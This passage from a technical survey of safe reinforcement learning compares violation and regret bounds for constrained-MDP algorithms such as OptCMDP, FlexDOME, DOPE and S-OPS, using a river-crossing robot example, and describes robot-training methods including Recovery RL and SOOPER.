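With S positions, A moves and H minutes, there are SAH combinations, and K episodes spread HK visits over them. The sum is largest if every combination gets the same number, which gives 2√(SAH × HK) = 2H√(SAK). Errors about where a move leads matter more, because they can change the cost of the whole remaining episode, by up to H minutes. If a move can lead to at most N positions, its estimated odds are off by about √(N/n) in total. This multiplies the sum by H√N, so hard violation is of order

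H² √(N × S × A × K),

leaving out constants and logarithms.

Efroni and colleagues' bound also has a term that hardly depends on K, (√N + H) × H²SA. If each move can lead to five positions, this term alone is about 90 million minutes. Their other version, OptCMDP-bonus, needs less computation because its program has only 24,000 unknowns. Instead of considering a range of possible odds, it subtracts a larger amount from the cost. This can make the predicted cost of an hour-long trip as low as −36,000 minutes, and the term that hardly depends on K rises to about 200 trillion minutes. Both versions have the same √K rate.

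### Why the price keeps swinging

Solving a large linear program before every episode is too slow for big tasks, so most practical methods subtract a weighted cost from the reward instead. Efroni and colleagues also analyzed two of these Lagrangian methods. One computes the best policy for the current weight before each episode, which is an ordinary planning problem without a constraint. The other only adjusts the policy slightly towards better actions. Both have bounds of order √K, but only on terminal violation.

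In the river example, any mixture of wading straight across and using the ford is equally good at a penalty of 8 per wet minute. The limit requires the robot to wade straight across on exactly a third of its trips, but a penalty of 8 doesn't determine that fraction. Just below 8 the robot always wades straight across, and just above 8 it always uses the ford, so the penalty has to keep crossing 8 to produce the right average.

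Smaller price changes make the robot stay with each route for longer, but it still switches between five minutes and two. Müller and colleagues saw the same thing in simulation, where a larger step size made the swings faster but no step size made them smaller.

### Damping the swings

Müller and colleagues' remedy is regularization, which adds terms to the problem that favor less extreme solutions. The plain primal-dual method adds η (C(π) − d) to the price λ after each episode, where η is the step size, and updates the policy by

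new π(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) × exp(η Q(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the expected future reward minus λ times the expected future cost if the robot makes move a at position s. The symbol ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The regularized updates are

new π(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) × exp(η Q⁺(s, a))

new λ = (1 − ητ) λ + η (C(π) − d).

Q⁺ includes a bonus of −τ log π(a|s) at every step, which is large for actions the policy rarely takes, so the policy keeps some randomness. The factor 1 − ητ shrinks the Lagrange multiplier slightly in every round. Both methods keep the multiplier between zero and a fixed upper limit. On a real task, the robot must replace the true Q and C with optimistic estimates, as in OptCMDP.

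If the river robot chooses optimally among its three routes under the regularized objective, the odds of wading rather than using the ford are exp((24 − 3λ)/τ) to 1, where 24 − 3λ is the extra reward for wading minus the penalty for its three extra minutes. These odds change smoothly with λ, so the robot no longer jumps from one route to the other at λ = 8, and the penalty can settle.

It settles slightly above the limit, though. The price stops changing when C(π) − d = τλ, so with τ = 0.01 and a price of about 8, the expected cost is 3.08 minutes. Stability also requires small steps. With η = 0.005, the price takes about 820 rounds to climb to 8, and the robot wades straight across in nearly all of them. The plain method with a step size of 1.5 gets there in three rounds but never settles. The table compares their hard violation, assuming that the robot knows the true costs:

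| Rounds | Plain | Regularized |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 670 minutes | 1,650 minutes |
| 10,000 | 6,670 minutes | 2,370 minutes |

So damping helps only in long runs. The remaining 0.08 minutes falls to zero only if τ is made smaller in longer runs, which requires a smaller η too.

Müller and colleagues set τ = K^(−1/7) and η proportional to K^(−5/7), where K is the number of episodes. They proved that hard violation and regret then both grow no faster than K^(13/14), or about K^0.93. This was the first such result for a primal-dual method with a practical running time. It assumes that some policy stays strictly within the limit, but the robot doesn't need to know it.

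These settings are far too cautious for the river. In a run of a million episodes, with a largest possible margin of three minutes, their formula gives a step size of about 0.00000004. Even if the robot waded straight across in every episode, the penalty weight would reach only 0.09, far below 8. Müller and colleagues also found the theoretical settings overly pessimistic and used different ones in their experiments.

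In those experiments, the algorithms learned randomly generated tasks with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. The researchers made reward and safety conflict, because otherwise an agent can satisfy the limit easily and no oscillation appears. The plain method still violated the limit regularly after 4,000 episodes, while the regularized method's oscillations died down. The plain method did better on terminal violation, so a comparison that allows cancellation would have favored it.

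They tried six combinations of settings for each algorithm, with five runs each, and reported the best combination. This tuning took 120,000 episodes per algorithm in a simulator, where violations do no harm. On a real robot, every violation during tuning would also count toward the total.

### A margin that shrinks

Later methods improved on K^(13/14). The table follows the comparison in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) and adds Efroni and colleagues' method. The last column shows how many times longer training must run to halve the average violation.

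| Method | Hard violation | Regret | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, 2020, linear program | √K | √K | 4 |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | K^(13/14) | K^(13/14) | 16,384 |
| Kitamura and colleagues, 2024 | K^(6/7) | K^(6/7) | 128 |
| Two price-based methods, 2025 | √K | √K | 4 |
| Zuo and colleagues, 2026 | nearly constant | K^(5/6) | about 2 |

The two methods from 2025 guarantee convergence only for the average of their policies, so the last policy could still be bad to deploy. An earlier method by Müller and colleagues also reached √K, but it needs a policy the team already knows is safe.

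The idea behind the nearly constant bound is to aim below the limit. Even a fixed margin helps. If the robot aims for 2.9 minutes and its hard violation of that target totals 100 minutes, at most 100/0.1 = 1,000 episodes can exceed the real limit of 3 minutes. Müller and colleagues use this argument to show that the fraction of unsafe episodes tends to zero if the margin shrinks at a suitable rate as runs get longer.

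FlexDOME, the algorithm by Zuo and colleagues, changes the margin during the run. It uses the regularized updates with a target of d minus a margin, and the margin, τ and η all shrink from episode to episode. For each episode after an initial phase, the proof gives two inequalities of this form:

amount over the limit ≤ max(0, error − margin)

reward lost ≤ error + (H/largest margin) × margin.

The error measures how far the policy and price still are from their ideal values, plus the bias from regularization. The margin lowers the first bound and raises the second. On the river, H divided by the largest possible margin is 60/3 = 20, so the second inequality allows a loss of up to 20 units of reward per minute of margin. The actual loss is 8, because a robot with a limit of two minutes has to use the ford every time and earns 24 instead of 32.

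Zuo and colleagues show that the error shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/6), apart from logarithms, where t is the episode number. They make the margin shrink no faster than the error and start it large enough that it eventually exceeds the error. From then on the robot stays within the limit, so the hard violation stops growing. This increases regret, because margins of t^(−1/6) add up to about 1.2 × K^(5/6) over K episodes.

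Earlier methods with shrinking margins only had to make the sum of the margins at least as large as the sum of the errors, which is enough to bound terminal violation but not hard violation.

The experiments used random tasks with 20 states, five actions and five steps, again with reward and safety in conflict. Over five runs, FlexDOME's violation per episode stayed near zero and its total stayed nearly flat, while the totals for the plain primal-dual method and Kitamura and colleagues' method kept growing. FlexDOME earned slightly less reward than Kitamura and colleagues' method when the limit was fixed. It also worked when the agent had to learn the limit from noisy readings. Without regularization, the large swings returned.

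But the researchers multiplied the margin by 0.00001 in these experiments, because the theoretical margin made learning too cautious. The proof needs the full margin, so it doesn't cover the version they tested.

The full margin would be far too large for the river. With a 5% chance of error, the formula starts with a margin of about 88 million minutes, while the limit is three minutes. The proof's second phase begins only when the margin has fallen to 1.5 minutes, half of the largest margin any policy could reach, and by the same formula that takes about 10^48 episodes. Until then, the proof allows the robot to exceed the limit by a full hour in every episode. This makes the "constant" in the bound about 6 × 10^49 minutes for the river, and it is constant only in that it barely depends on K.

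The robot would probably do much better than that in practice. A target it can't meet would raise the penalty to its maximum, and the robot would soon avoid any water it had learned about. But this is a guess, and the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Larger worlds and changing limits

A robot with cameras and joint sensors has too many states to count visits to each one. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026) replaces the table of states with a list of features, such as depth and current speed. The designer must supply these features, and the reward, the cost and the probability of each next state must be linear in them. The bounds then depend on the number of features rather than the number of states.

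Both regret and hard violation grow no faster than √K, even if the rewards and costs change arbitrarily between episodes. The bounds require only that some policy meets the limit in every episode, even if none stays strictly within it, and regret is measured against the best policy that meets the limit. The algorithm keeps a running total of its predicted violations, and the penalty weight rises exponentially with that total. In each episode, the algorithm subtracts a small, self-adjusting amount from the total, which keeps the weight stable without the extra randomness that limited earlier work to bounds of K^(3/4).

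This doesn't contradict Aggarwal's proof that noisy readings make hard violation difficult to control when the constraint changes. Yu and colleagues assume that after each episode the robot learns the exact costs of all moves, including those it didn't make. On the river, a daily map of which positions were under water could provide those costs. But the odds of where each move leads must stay the same, and a rising river usually changes the current.

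Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, ask how many episodes an agent needs to find a good final policy. If the policy may miss the best reward by ε and exceed the limit by ε, their algorithm needs about

S × A × H³/ε²

episodes, again without constants and logarithms. If the final policy may not exceed the limit at all, the number rises to S × A × H⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ is the largest possible margin. For the river, with ε = 1 and ζ = 3, that is about 86 million episodes in the first case and 35 billion in the second.

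Their method also handles oscillation differently. Before each episode, it repeatedly updates the penalty weights on its estimated model and mixes the resulting policies into one. The oscillation therefore happens only during this computation, and the robot runs only the mixture. The paper still allows cancellation when it measures violation during training, so it doesn't bound hard violation.

The first formula matches the known lower bound for tasks with no safety limit, so no algorithm can do much better on the hardest tasks of a given size. The large numbers come from treating every position at every minute as a separate thing to learn, not just from a weakness in the proof.

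### When a bound becomes informative

The river robot can spend at most 60 minutes over its limit in an hour-long episode, so its hard violation over K episodes is at most 60K. A bound is informative only when it is below 60K, so one common-sense test is to find how many episodes that takes.

Take a bound of H²√(S³AK), which is looser than the one derived above but needs no information about where moves can lead. It falls below HK when

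K > H² × S³ × A = 3,600 × 1,000,000 × 4,

or after about 14 billion episodes. At one hour per episode, that would take 1.6 million years. The table applies the same test to the other bounds, ignoring constants and logarithms except in the last row.

| Bound | Episodes before it is informative |
|---|---|
| H²√(S³AK) | 14 billion |
| H²√(NSAK), with N = 5 | 7 million |
| The same, with Efroni and colleagues' fixed term | 10 million |
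| Yu and colleagues, with ten features | 270 million |
| Müller and colleagues, K^(13/14) | 10^74 |
| Zuo and colleagues, nearly constant | 10^48 |

Ranking the bounds by how soon they become useful almost reverses their ranking by growth rate. The nearly constant bound grows most slowly but takes longer than almost any other to become useful, while the bound for the 2020 linear program becomes useful soonest.

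Better proofs could reduce these numbers considerably. Liu and colleagues cite √(SAH³K) as the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee on tasks without a safety limit, and some algorithms achieve it. A bound of that size on hard violation would become informative after SAH = 24,000 episodes, which is still nearly three years of back-to-back hour-long trips.

A simpler description of the task also helps. If the team divided the river into ten positions, allowed two moves, used ten steps of six minutes and ensured that each move led to at most three positions, H²√(NSAK) would become informative after 6,000 episodes. But one large position might contain both a shallow ledge and a deep channel. The probability of each next state would then depend on how the robot got there, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

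All of these bounds are for the worst possible river, and the robot may do far better on a particular one. In the experiments, the regularized methods settled within a few thousand episodes on tasks for which their bounds would still be meaningless. An engineer therefore can't use the bounds to choose a cap or to predict how many minutes a 500-episode run will spend over the limit.

The growth rates are more useful for comparing algorithms. They show that a plain primal-dual method may keep breaking the limit no matter how long it trains, and that regularization or a margin can prevent this. An engineer can check for the problem in a simulator by comparing total hard violation after, say, 1,000 and 4,000 episodes. The total will roughly double if it is growing like √K, but quadruple if the learner is still breaking the limit as much per episode as before. This check is much harder on a real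 river, because a single trip doesn't reveal a policy's average.

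## Staying within the limit in every episode with a known safe policy

The methods so far let the robot exceed the limit while it learns what is safe. If the team knows before training that some policy stays below the limit, the robot can follow this safe baseline policy while it knows nothing else. Several algorithms use such a policy to achieve zero violation, which means that, with high probability, the policy in every episode has an expected cost within the limit.

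Suppose the river team's baseline policy is to toss a coin to decide whether to go by the ford or stay on the bank. Its expected cost is 1 minute and its expected reward is 12. The limit is 3 minutes, so the baseline's safety margin is 2 minutes.

### Why the robot needs a safe policy at the start

Suppose a river has only two routes, upstream and downstream. One takes two minutes in the water and the other takes five, but the robot doesn't know which is which, and the limit is three minutes. If the robot goes upstream with probability p, its expected time in the water is 2 + 3p if upstream is the slow route and 5 − 3p if downstream is. Staying within the limit requires p to be at most 1/3 in the first case and at least 2/3 in the second. No value of p satisfies both, so whatever the robot does in its first episode, it breaks the limit in at least one of the two cases. Each case has a safe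 policy with a margin of one minute, but the robot doesn't know which policy that is.

*Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making* (Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for decisions that branch like a tree. In general, if an algorithm meets a safety threshold in every round with high probability, its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Regret can grow more slowly if the learner knows a strategy strictly below the threshold. The learner needs the gap between the strategy and the threshold to explore in the early rounds, when it has little information, as *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) explains.

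A safe baseline isn't enough if the robot can learn nothing from it, and staying on the bank reveals nothing about the current. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) proves that a learner that must be safe in every round never gets beyond its known safe actions if data from them can't show that any other action is safe. The river robot can still try other routes because its limit applies to an average. If an untried route could take the whole hour, the robot can take it with probability 1/20 and otherwise stay on the bank, for an expected cost of at most 60/20 = 3 minutes.

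In many applications the baseline is to do nothing, as Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*. Doing nothing is safe for a robot on a riverbank, but not for a drone in flight or a car in traffic. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the baseline for driving could be a cautious rule-based controller with strict speed limits.

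Most of these algorithms also need the baseline's expected cost. Li and colleagues show that a learner can estimate it conservatively and still have zero violation, since running the baseline is safe. But with a pull-out after 15 minutes, the team needs about 1,350 trips to be 95% sure that the true average is at most half a minute above the measured one, and those trips alone would wear out a set of joints.

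### Pessimistic about cost, optimistic about reward

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, introduced OptPess-LP. It keeps the same records as OptCMDP, but it treats uncertain costs as higher than the data suggest, where OptCMDP treats them as lower. Before each episode, it does the following:

1. Raise the estimated cost of every move by an allowance for error, and raise its estimated reward by a larger allowance.
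2. Use the raised costs to calculate the baseline's pessimistic cost. If this is at least (limit + baseline cost)/2, run the baseline.
3. Otherwise, consider every policy whose pessimistic cost is within the limit, and run the one with the highest optimistic reward.

With a limit of 3 minutes and a baseline cost of 1 minute, the robot switches from the baseline when the baseline's pessimistic cost falls below 2 minutes. This leaves at least one minute for less familiar moves. If the robot switched at exactly 3 minutes, the baseline might still be the only policy it could use.

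The cost allowance is 1 + HS error widths of the kind OptCMDP uses, where H is the number of minutes and S is the number of positions. One width covers the error in the move's own cost, and the other HS cover errors about where the move leads, with H widths for each of the S next positions. With high probability, every policy's pessimistic cost is therefore at least its true cost, so any policy whose pessimistic cost is within the limit also meets the limit on the river.

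Caution about cost makes the robot avoid unfamiliar moves, so the algorithm counteracts it with optimism about reward. If m is the baseline's margin, the algorithm adds 1 + 4H/m units to a move's reward for every minute that uncertainty adds to its cost. With a margin of 2, that is 121 units per minute. The robot therefore tends to spend its spare minutes on unfamiliar moves.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, OptPess-LP has zero violation in all K episodes and regret of order

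(H³/m) × √(S³AK) + H⁵S³A/min(m, m²),

where A is the number of moves. The second term does not grow with K, apart from logarithms, and includes the reward lost while the robot repeats the baseline.

On the river, OptPess-LP would hardly explore. In a run of a million episodes with a 5% chance of error, it counts a move the robot has never tried as about 35,000 minutes in the water. Even after the switch, the robot could include an untried move in at most about one episode in 12,000, but it would never reach the switch. The baseline's pessimistic cost has to fall below 2 minutes first, and if the baseline always made the same 60 moves, that cost would still be about 2,100 minutes after a million repetitions.

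### Leaving the baseline sooner

In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) ran OptPess-LP on small simulated tasks and found that it kept choosing the baseline for long stretches. Their own algorithm, also called DOPE, adds OptCMDP's optimism about where each move leads. This optimism may make a policy look safer than it is, so DOPE adds an allowance to the cost that is large enough to cover the difference.

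DOPE's allowance also depends on how predictable a move is. If a move has always led to the same position, the uncertainty about where it leads shrinks like 1/n after n tries, instead of 1/√n. For a baseline that makes the same 60 moves every time, with no slips, the pessimistic cost would fall within the limit after about 30 million episodes. OptPess-LP would need more than six trillion episodes before switching away from the baseline.

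Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the allowance further with DOPE+. DOPE assumes that each move could change the remaining cost by a full hour. But an episode lasts only 60 minutes, so the remaining cost can't change by an hour at each of the 60 steps. Yu and colleagues show that the variances over a whole episode add up to at most 2H², compared with H³ under DOPE's assumption. They also fixed a flaw in DOPE, whose allowance could grow as data came in, although its proof requires the allowance to shrink.

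Both changes lower the leading term of the regret bound, DOPE's by a factor of √S and DOPE+'s by a further √H, or about 10 and 8 on the river. They also shorten the phase in which the robot runs only the baseline. The table gives the bounds on its length, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Method | Baseline episodes | On the river, with a margin of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | H⁴S³A/min(m, m²) | 26 trillion |
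| DOPE | H⁴S²A/m² | 130 billion |
| DOPE+ | H³S²A/m² | 2.2 billion |

Ignoring constants makes DOPE+ look better than it is. In a million-episode run, its formula counts an untried move as about 260 trillion minutes, so its advantage on the river would take far longer to appear than you would expect from the table.

The baseline phase never breaks the limit, but it still adds to the total. At one minute per episode, its 2.2 billion episodes would wear out more than two million sets of joints. A team worried about wear would need a baseline that stays out of the water.

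In practice, these algorithms can do much better than their bounds. Bura and colleagues tested DOPE on tasks such as moving around a three-position circle and streaming media with limited use of a fast connection. Each baseline policy used only a fifth of the permitted cost. OptCMDP broke the limit during learning, while DOPE and OptPess-LP never did, and DOPE had much less regret than OptPess-LP. Yu and colleagues ran DOPE and DOPE+ for 200,000 episodes on a modified, 30-step version of the circle task. Neither broke the limit, and DOPE+ had less regret. These tasks are all far smaller than the river, and none resembles controlling a physical robot.

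*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) seeks the same guarantee for larger tasks, described by features instead of a table of states. In simpler problems without states, the learner can ensure that a cautious plan always exists by including one known safe action. The paper explains that this method is hard to extend to the larger tasks because their limit applies to whole policies rather than single actions.

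Another extension could reduce the total time in the water when the team has several goals. The river robot might have to balance speed against battery life, and the team might later change which matters more. With Li and colleagues' method, the robot explores safely before anyone chooses the balance. The team can then calculate a safe policy for any balance from the same data, without sending the robot on more trips.

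### Trying an untested policy some of the time

OptPess-LP and DOPE run only the baseline until their cautious calculation allows another policy. S-OPS, the algorithm by Stradi and colleagues, can try other policies from the first episode. It also works even if the rewards change arbitrarily between episodes, as they would if the casualty kept moving, but the cost distribution must stay the same.

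S-OPS picks a candidate policy that would meet the limit if the uncertain costs turned out low. It then calculates w, the candidate's pessimistic cost, which is never more than the length of the episode. If w is within the limit, the robot runs the candidate. If not, it runs the baseline with probability

(w − limit)/(w − baseline cost)

and the candidate otherwise, and it follows whichever it draws for the whole episode. With w = 7, the probability of the baseline is (7 − 3)/(7 − 1) = 2/3. The expected cost is then at most 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 7 = 3 minutes, exactly the limit. In the first episode the robot knows nothing, so w is 60 and it runs the baseline with probability 57/59. That leaves about a 3% chance of trying something new.

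Zero violation means the expected cost before the draw is within the limit, so individual trips can still exceed it. If the candidate actually takes seven minutes, about 300 of the 900 episodes take that long while the recorded violation is zero. If violation were measured after the draw, those episodes would add up to 1,200 minutes of hard violation.

### Why a baseline close to the limit slows learning

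The mixing rule works like a budget. Call the amount by which w exceeds the limit the feared excess. When the robot mixes,

chance of baseline × baseline's margin = chance of candidate × feared excess.

In the example, 2/3 × 2 = 1/3 × 4. The baseline has to save as many minutes, on average, as the candidate might overspend. If it saves little, the robot has to run it often for each experiment, as the chances of trying the candidate show:

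| Candidate's pessimistic cost | Baseline margin of 2 | Baseline margin of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3% | 1% |
| 7 | 33% | 11% |
| 5 | 50% | 20% |
| 4 | 67% | 33% |

The growth of regret follows from the same equation. The feared excess shrinks roughly like 1/√n as the robot gathers data, so over K episodes it adds up to about √K across those that run the candidate. The number of baseline episodes is that sum divided by the margin m, or about √K/m. Zuo and Stradi used this idea to prove that S-OPS has regret of order √K/m. The original analysis gave √K/m² for margins below one, because it did not account for the robot running a candidate less often when the candidate's feared excess is large.

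The bound treats every baseline episode as a heavy loss, but some baselines earn much more than others. For each minute of feared excess that the robot risks, the baseline episodes on the river have these costs:

| Baseline | Margin | Baseline episodes | Reward lost | Minutes in the water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the bank | 3 | 1/3 | 10.7 | 0 |
| Coin toss between bank and ford | 2 | 1/2 | 10 | 0.5 |
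| Ford, known to take 2 minutes | 1 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Ford, known only to take at most 2.5 | 1/2 | 2 | 16 | 4 |

If the team knows the ford's cost accurately, the ford loses the least reward, even though its margin is a third of the bank's. This may explain why less cautious baselines led to somewhat lower regret in the DOPE experiments. For a team that cares about wear, the bank is still the better choice.

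If the only known baseline has a small margin, the robot can look for a better one before it tries to earn rewards. MA-OPS, from Zuo and Stradi, keeps an optimistic estimate of ρ, the largest margin any policy could reach, and a pessimistic estimate of the margin of the best policy it has found. It stops searching when the pessimistic estimate is at least half the optimistic one. It uses the same mixing rule throughout the search, so it stays within the limit. It then runs S-OPS with the new baseline.

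With high probability, MA-OPS has zero violation and regret of order

√K/ρ + 1/(mρ).

The first term comes from learning with the better baseline, and the second comes from finding that baseline. If the river team knows only that the ford takes at most two and a half minutes, m is 1/2 and ρ is 3. The first term is then six times smaller than with S-OPS, and the small starting margin matters only during the search. These formulas leave out the size of the task. When it is included, the bound on the search alone is about 350 billion episodes on the river.

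### What no safe algorithm can avoid

Zuo and Stradi also prove that every algorithm with zero violation must have regret of at least this order on some task, so no such algorithm can improve on MA-OPS except in logarithmic factors and in how the bound depends on the size of the task. Their proof uses tasks with only one state and three actions, and each term in the lower bound comes from a different pair of tasks that the learner can't quickly tell apart.

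For the √K/ρ term, the most rewarding action has a cost exactly at the limit in one task and about 1/√K above it in the other. The learner can't reliably tell these costs apart in K episodes. To be safe in both tasks, it has to offset a possible excess of 1/√K in every episode by sometimes choosing a safer, less rewarding action. That action lowers the cost by at most ρ, so the learner has to choose it with probability of about 1/(ρ√K). Over K episodes, the lost reward adds up to about √K/ρ, even if the most rewarding action was safe.

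For the 1/(mρ) term, two promising actions swap costs between the tasks, so the action with the large margin in one task is unsafe in the other. Until the learner knows which task it faces, the baseline's small margin has to offset the risk of trying either action, and the learner can try them in only about m/ρ of its episodes. Each try provides information of order ρ², so the learner gains about mρ per episode and needs about 1/(mρ) episodes to find out which action is safe.

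For example, if costs range from 0 to 1, ρ is 0.1 and there are 10,000 episodes, the first term is 1,000. The second is 1,000 if m is 0.01 but 10,000 if m is 0.001, so the search takes ten times as long when the baseline is ten times closer to the limit.

Worst-case regret still grows as the margin ρ shrinks if an algorithm allows only a little violation. Stradi and colleagues had already proved that any algorithm whose hard violation grows more slowly than √K must have regret of order √K/ρ on some task. OptCMDP has a regret bound that doesn't depend on ρ, but its violation can grow like √K.

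### When nobody knows which policy is safe

The team may be sure that a safe policy exists without knowing what it is. In that case, as the two-route river example shows, zero violation can't be guaranteed, but the robot can keep the total below a constant that doesn't grow with the length of training. Two algorithms do this, and they bound different totals.

OptPess-PrimalDual, the second algorithm by Liu and colleagues, needs to know only the expected cost of some safe policy, such as 1 minute. It is a primal-dual method that uses ordinary planning instead of the linear program, and it aims below the limit by a margin that shrinks roughly like 1/√k, where k is the episode number. Early on, no policy can meet the target, and the robot may exceed the limit. Later, the robot stays far enough below the limit to offset the earlier excess. The algorithm therefore bounds terminal violation but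 not hard violation, which is enough for a team worried only about wear.

CV-OPS, by Stradi and colleagues, doesn't need to know any safe policy's cost. It has two phases:

1. Ignore the reward and learn to lower the cost. If there are several limits, a second learner keeps shifting attention to the one in most danger. Stop once the average cost is clearly below the limit, allowing for noise.
2. Take a random mixture of all the policies used so far as the baseline, with a cautious estimate of its margin, and run S-OPS.

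With high probability, the robot breaks the limit only in the first phase, so its hard violation has a bound that doesn't depend on K. The table compares the guarantees, showing only how they depend on the margins and the number of episodes:

| Method | What the team must know | What it bounds | Bound | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | A safe policy and its cost | Hard violation | 0 | √K/m + 1/min(m, m²) |
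| DOPE+ | A safe policy and its cost | Hard violation | 0 | √K/m + 1/m² |
| S-OPS | A safe policy and a bound on its cost | Hard violation | 0 | √K/m |
| MA-OPS | A safe policy and a bound on its cost | Hard violation | 0 | √K/ρ + 1/(mρ) |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | The cost of some safe policy | Terminal violation | 1/m² | √K/m + 1/m² |
| CV-OPS | That a safe policy exists | Hard violation | 1/ρ⁴ | √K/min(ρ, ρ²) + 1/ρ⁴ |

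For OptPess-PrimalDual, m is the margin of the safe policy whose cost the team knows.

As with FlexDOME, a bound that stays constant can still be enormous. For the river, OptPess-PrimalDual's first target is about 170 million minutes below the limit. Its bound on terminal violation is about 740 trillion minutes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving the largest margin makes the CV-OPS bound 16 times larger, although Stradi and colleagues note that a better learner in the first phase could reduce that factor to four.

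A real robot might stop breaking the limit long before these bounds suggest, because the first phase of CV-OPS rewards it only for staying dry, and it could soon learn to remain on the bank. But even if it never entered the water, the stopping rule would require more than 150,000 episodes, or about 17 years of hour-long attempts, before the robot could start learning to cross. A team that already knows the bank is safe can skip this phase by supplying "stay on the bank" as the baseline policy.

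## Training on physical robots: methods and recorded violations

The algorithms that start from a known safe policy keep a separate estimate for every state, action and time step, but a physical robot has too many states for that. In one of the trials below, a race car's software represents the car's state with 45 numbers, and dividing each into ten levels would give 10^45 combinations. Methods for real robots therefore learn a model that predicts what happens next in any situation, including new ones, and estimates how wrong each prediction might be. This error estimate replaces the visit counts used in the finite-state theory.

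### Handing over to a recovery policy

In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) tried an early method of this kind on a da Vinci surgical robot, whose arms are expensive and delicate. The method uses two policies, a task policy trained only to maximize reward and a recovery policy trained only to avoid violations. Before each action, a neural network called the safety critic estimates the probability that the proposed action will lead to a violation. If the estimate is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

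The critic needs examples of violations to learn to predict them. The researchers therefore placed the arm at random starting points, steered it towards the nearest obstacle and recorded 6,000 steps, 649 of which were violations. The arm then had to learn from camera images to bring its tip within two millimetres of a target without touching the 3D-printed obstacles around it. Another neural network detected collisions from the motor currents and joint positions.

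Each method had three training runs. Recovery RL generally had fewer collisions and more successes than a Lagrangian method or a learner with no constraint. The main score was

(successes + 1)/(violations + 1),

and Recovery RL scored about three times as high as the next best method. But a good score doesn't imply a small total. A robot with 100 successes and 9 violations scores 10.1, and one with 1,000 successes and 99 violations scores 10.0. An episode ended at the first collision, so a run couldn't have more collisions than episodes, but that is a very weak bound. A team with a cap on collisions would also have to count the 649 violating steps from before training.

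Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked which policy was in control at each violation. In most of their simulated tasks, it was usually the recovery policy, which means the critic had detected the danger but the robot couldn't escape it. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was never in control when a violation occurred. The critic had failed to detect the danger, so a better recovery policy would not have prevented those collisions.

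### A running count of cost

SOOPER, from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), switches policies in a similar way but also treats uncertainty as a danger. It needs a cautious starting policy, called the prior policy, which can come from a simulator or old data. It also needs a model that predicts the next state, with an error band, for every state and action.

During an episode, SOOPER keeps a running count of the cost so far. Before each action, it calculates what the rest of the episode would cost if the robot took that action and then followed the prior policy. This calculation is pessimistic, because it adds a charge for uncertainty at every step:

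pessimistic future cost = expected sum of (cost + λ × uncertainty).

The robot takes the exploratory action only if

cost so far + pessimistic future cost < limit.

Otherwise the prior policy chooses the action. The following example ignores discounting.

Suppose the river robot has spent one minute in the water, and its limit is three. Another step towards the middle takes one minute, and the model predicts that the prior policy would need at most half a minute to get out from there. The sum is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, which is under the limit, so the robot takes the step. A further step would take another minute, and getting out after that could take one more. The sum is then 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, which is over the limit, so the prior policy takes over. The previous check established that it needs at most half a minute to leave the water, so the trip ends at 2.5 minutes or less.

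S-OPS, from the finite-state theory, chooses between the safe baseline policy and an untested one at the start of each episode, while SOOPER can revise that choice at every step. If the robot happens to have spent little time in the water, it can explore more. If the current has delayed it, the prior policy takes over sooner.

The agent plans its exploration inside the learned model. A simulated episode ends where the prior policy would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward that policy would earn from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid the handover if it finds a better route that is also safe. It also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain places. Without this bonus, it might never collect the data needed to show that the best policy is safe.

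Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the limit in every episode. The proof assumes the following:

1. Random disturbances add to the next state and follow a bell curve.
2. Small changes in the state or action cause only small changes in the reward, the cost and the next state, and the team knows how small.
3. The true dynamics belong to a known family of functions, and the team knows a bound on how complicated they are.
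4. The model is calibrated, meaning that the true dynamics lie inside its error bands for every state and action.
5. The prior policy meets the limit under every version of the dynamics that the team's initial knowledge allows.

This is zero violation, which doesn't cap the total cost. The regret over K episodes also has a bound of order Γ^(7/2) × √K, where Γ measures how much the robot could still learn about its surroundings. This bound grows more slowly than K only if Γ grows more slowly than K^(1/7), so the surroundings have to be fairly simple.

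The theorem also prescribes a very large charge for uncertainty:

λ = C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n) × β/σ.

Here γ is the discount factor, n is the number of state variables, β is the width of the error bands in standard deviations, σ is the size of the random disturbances, and C is usually the largest cost per step. With γ = 0.99, n = 7, σ = 0.1 and both C and β equal to 1, λ is about 3,600. An accumulated uncertainty of less than 0.001 would then use up a limit of 3, and the robot would hardly ever explore. In the experiments, the researchers treated λ as an adjustable setting. On a task with a pole on a cart, higher values made the robot stay within the limit more reliably, with little loss of reward.

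The experiments also use several neural networks, trained on the same data, in place of the model in the proof. Where the networks disagree, the software treats the prediction as uncertain. Wendl and colleagues found these uncertainty estimates reliable in practice, but the proof doesn't establish that the networks' error bands contain the true values.

### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

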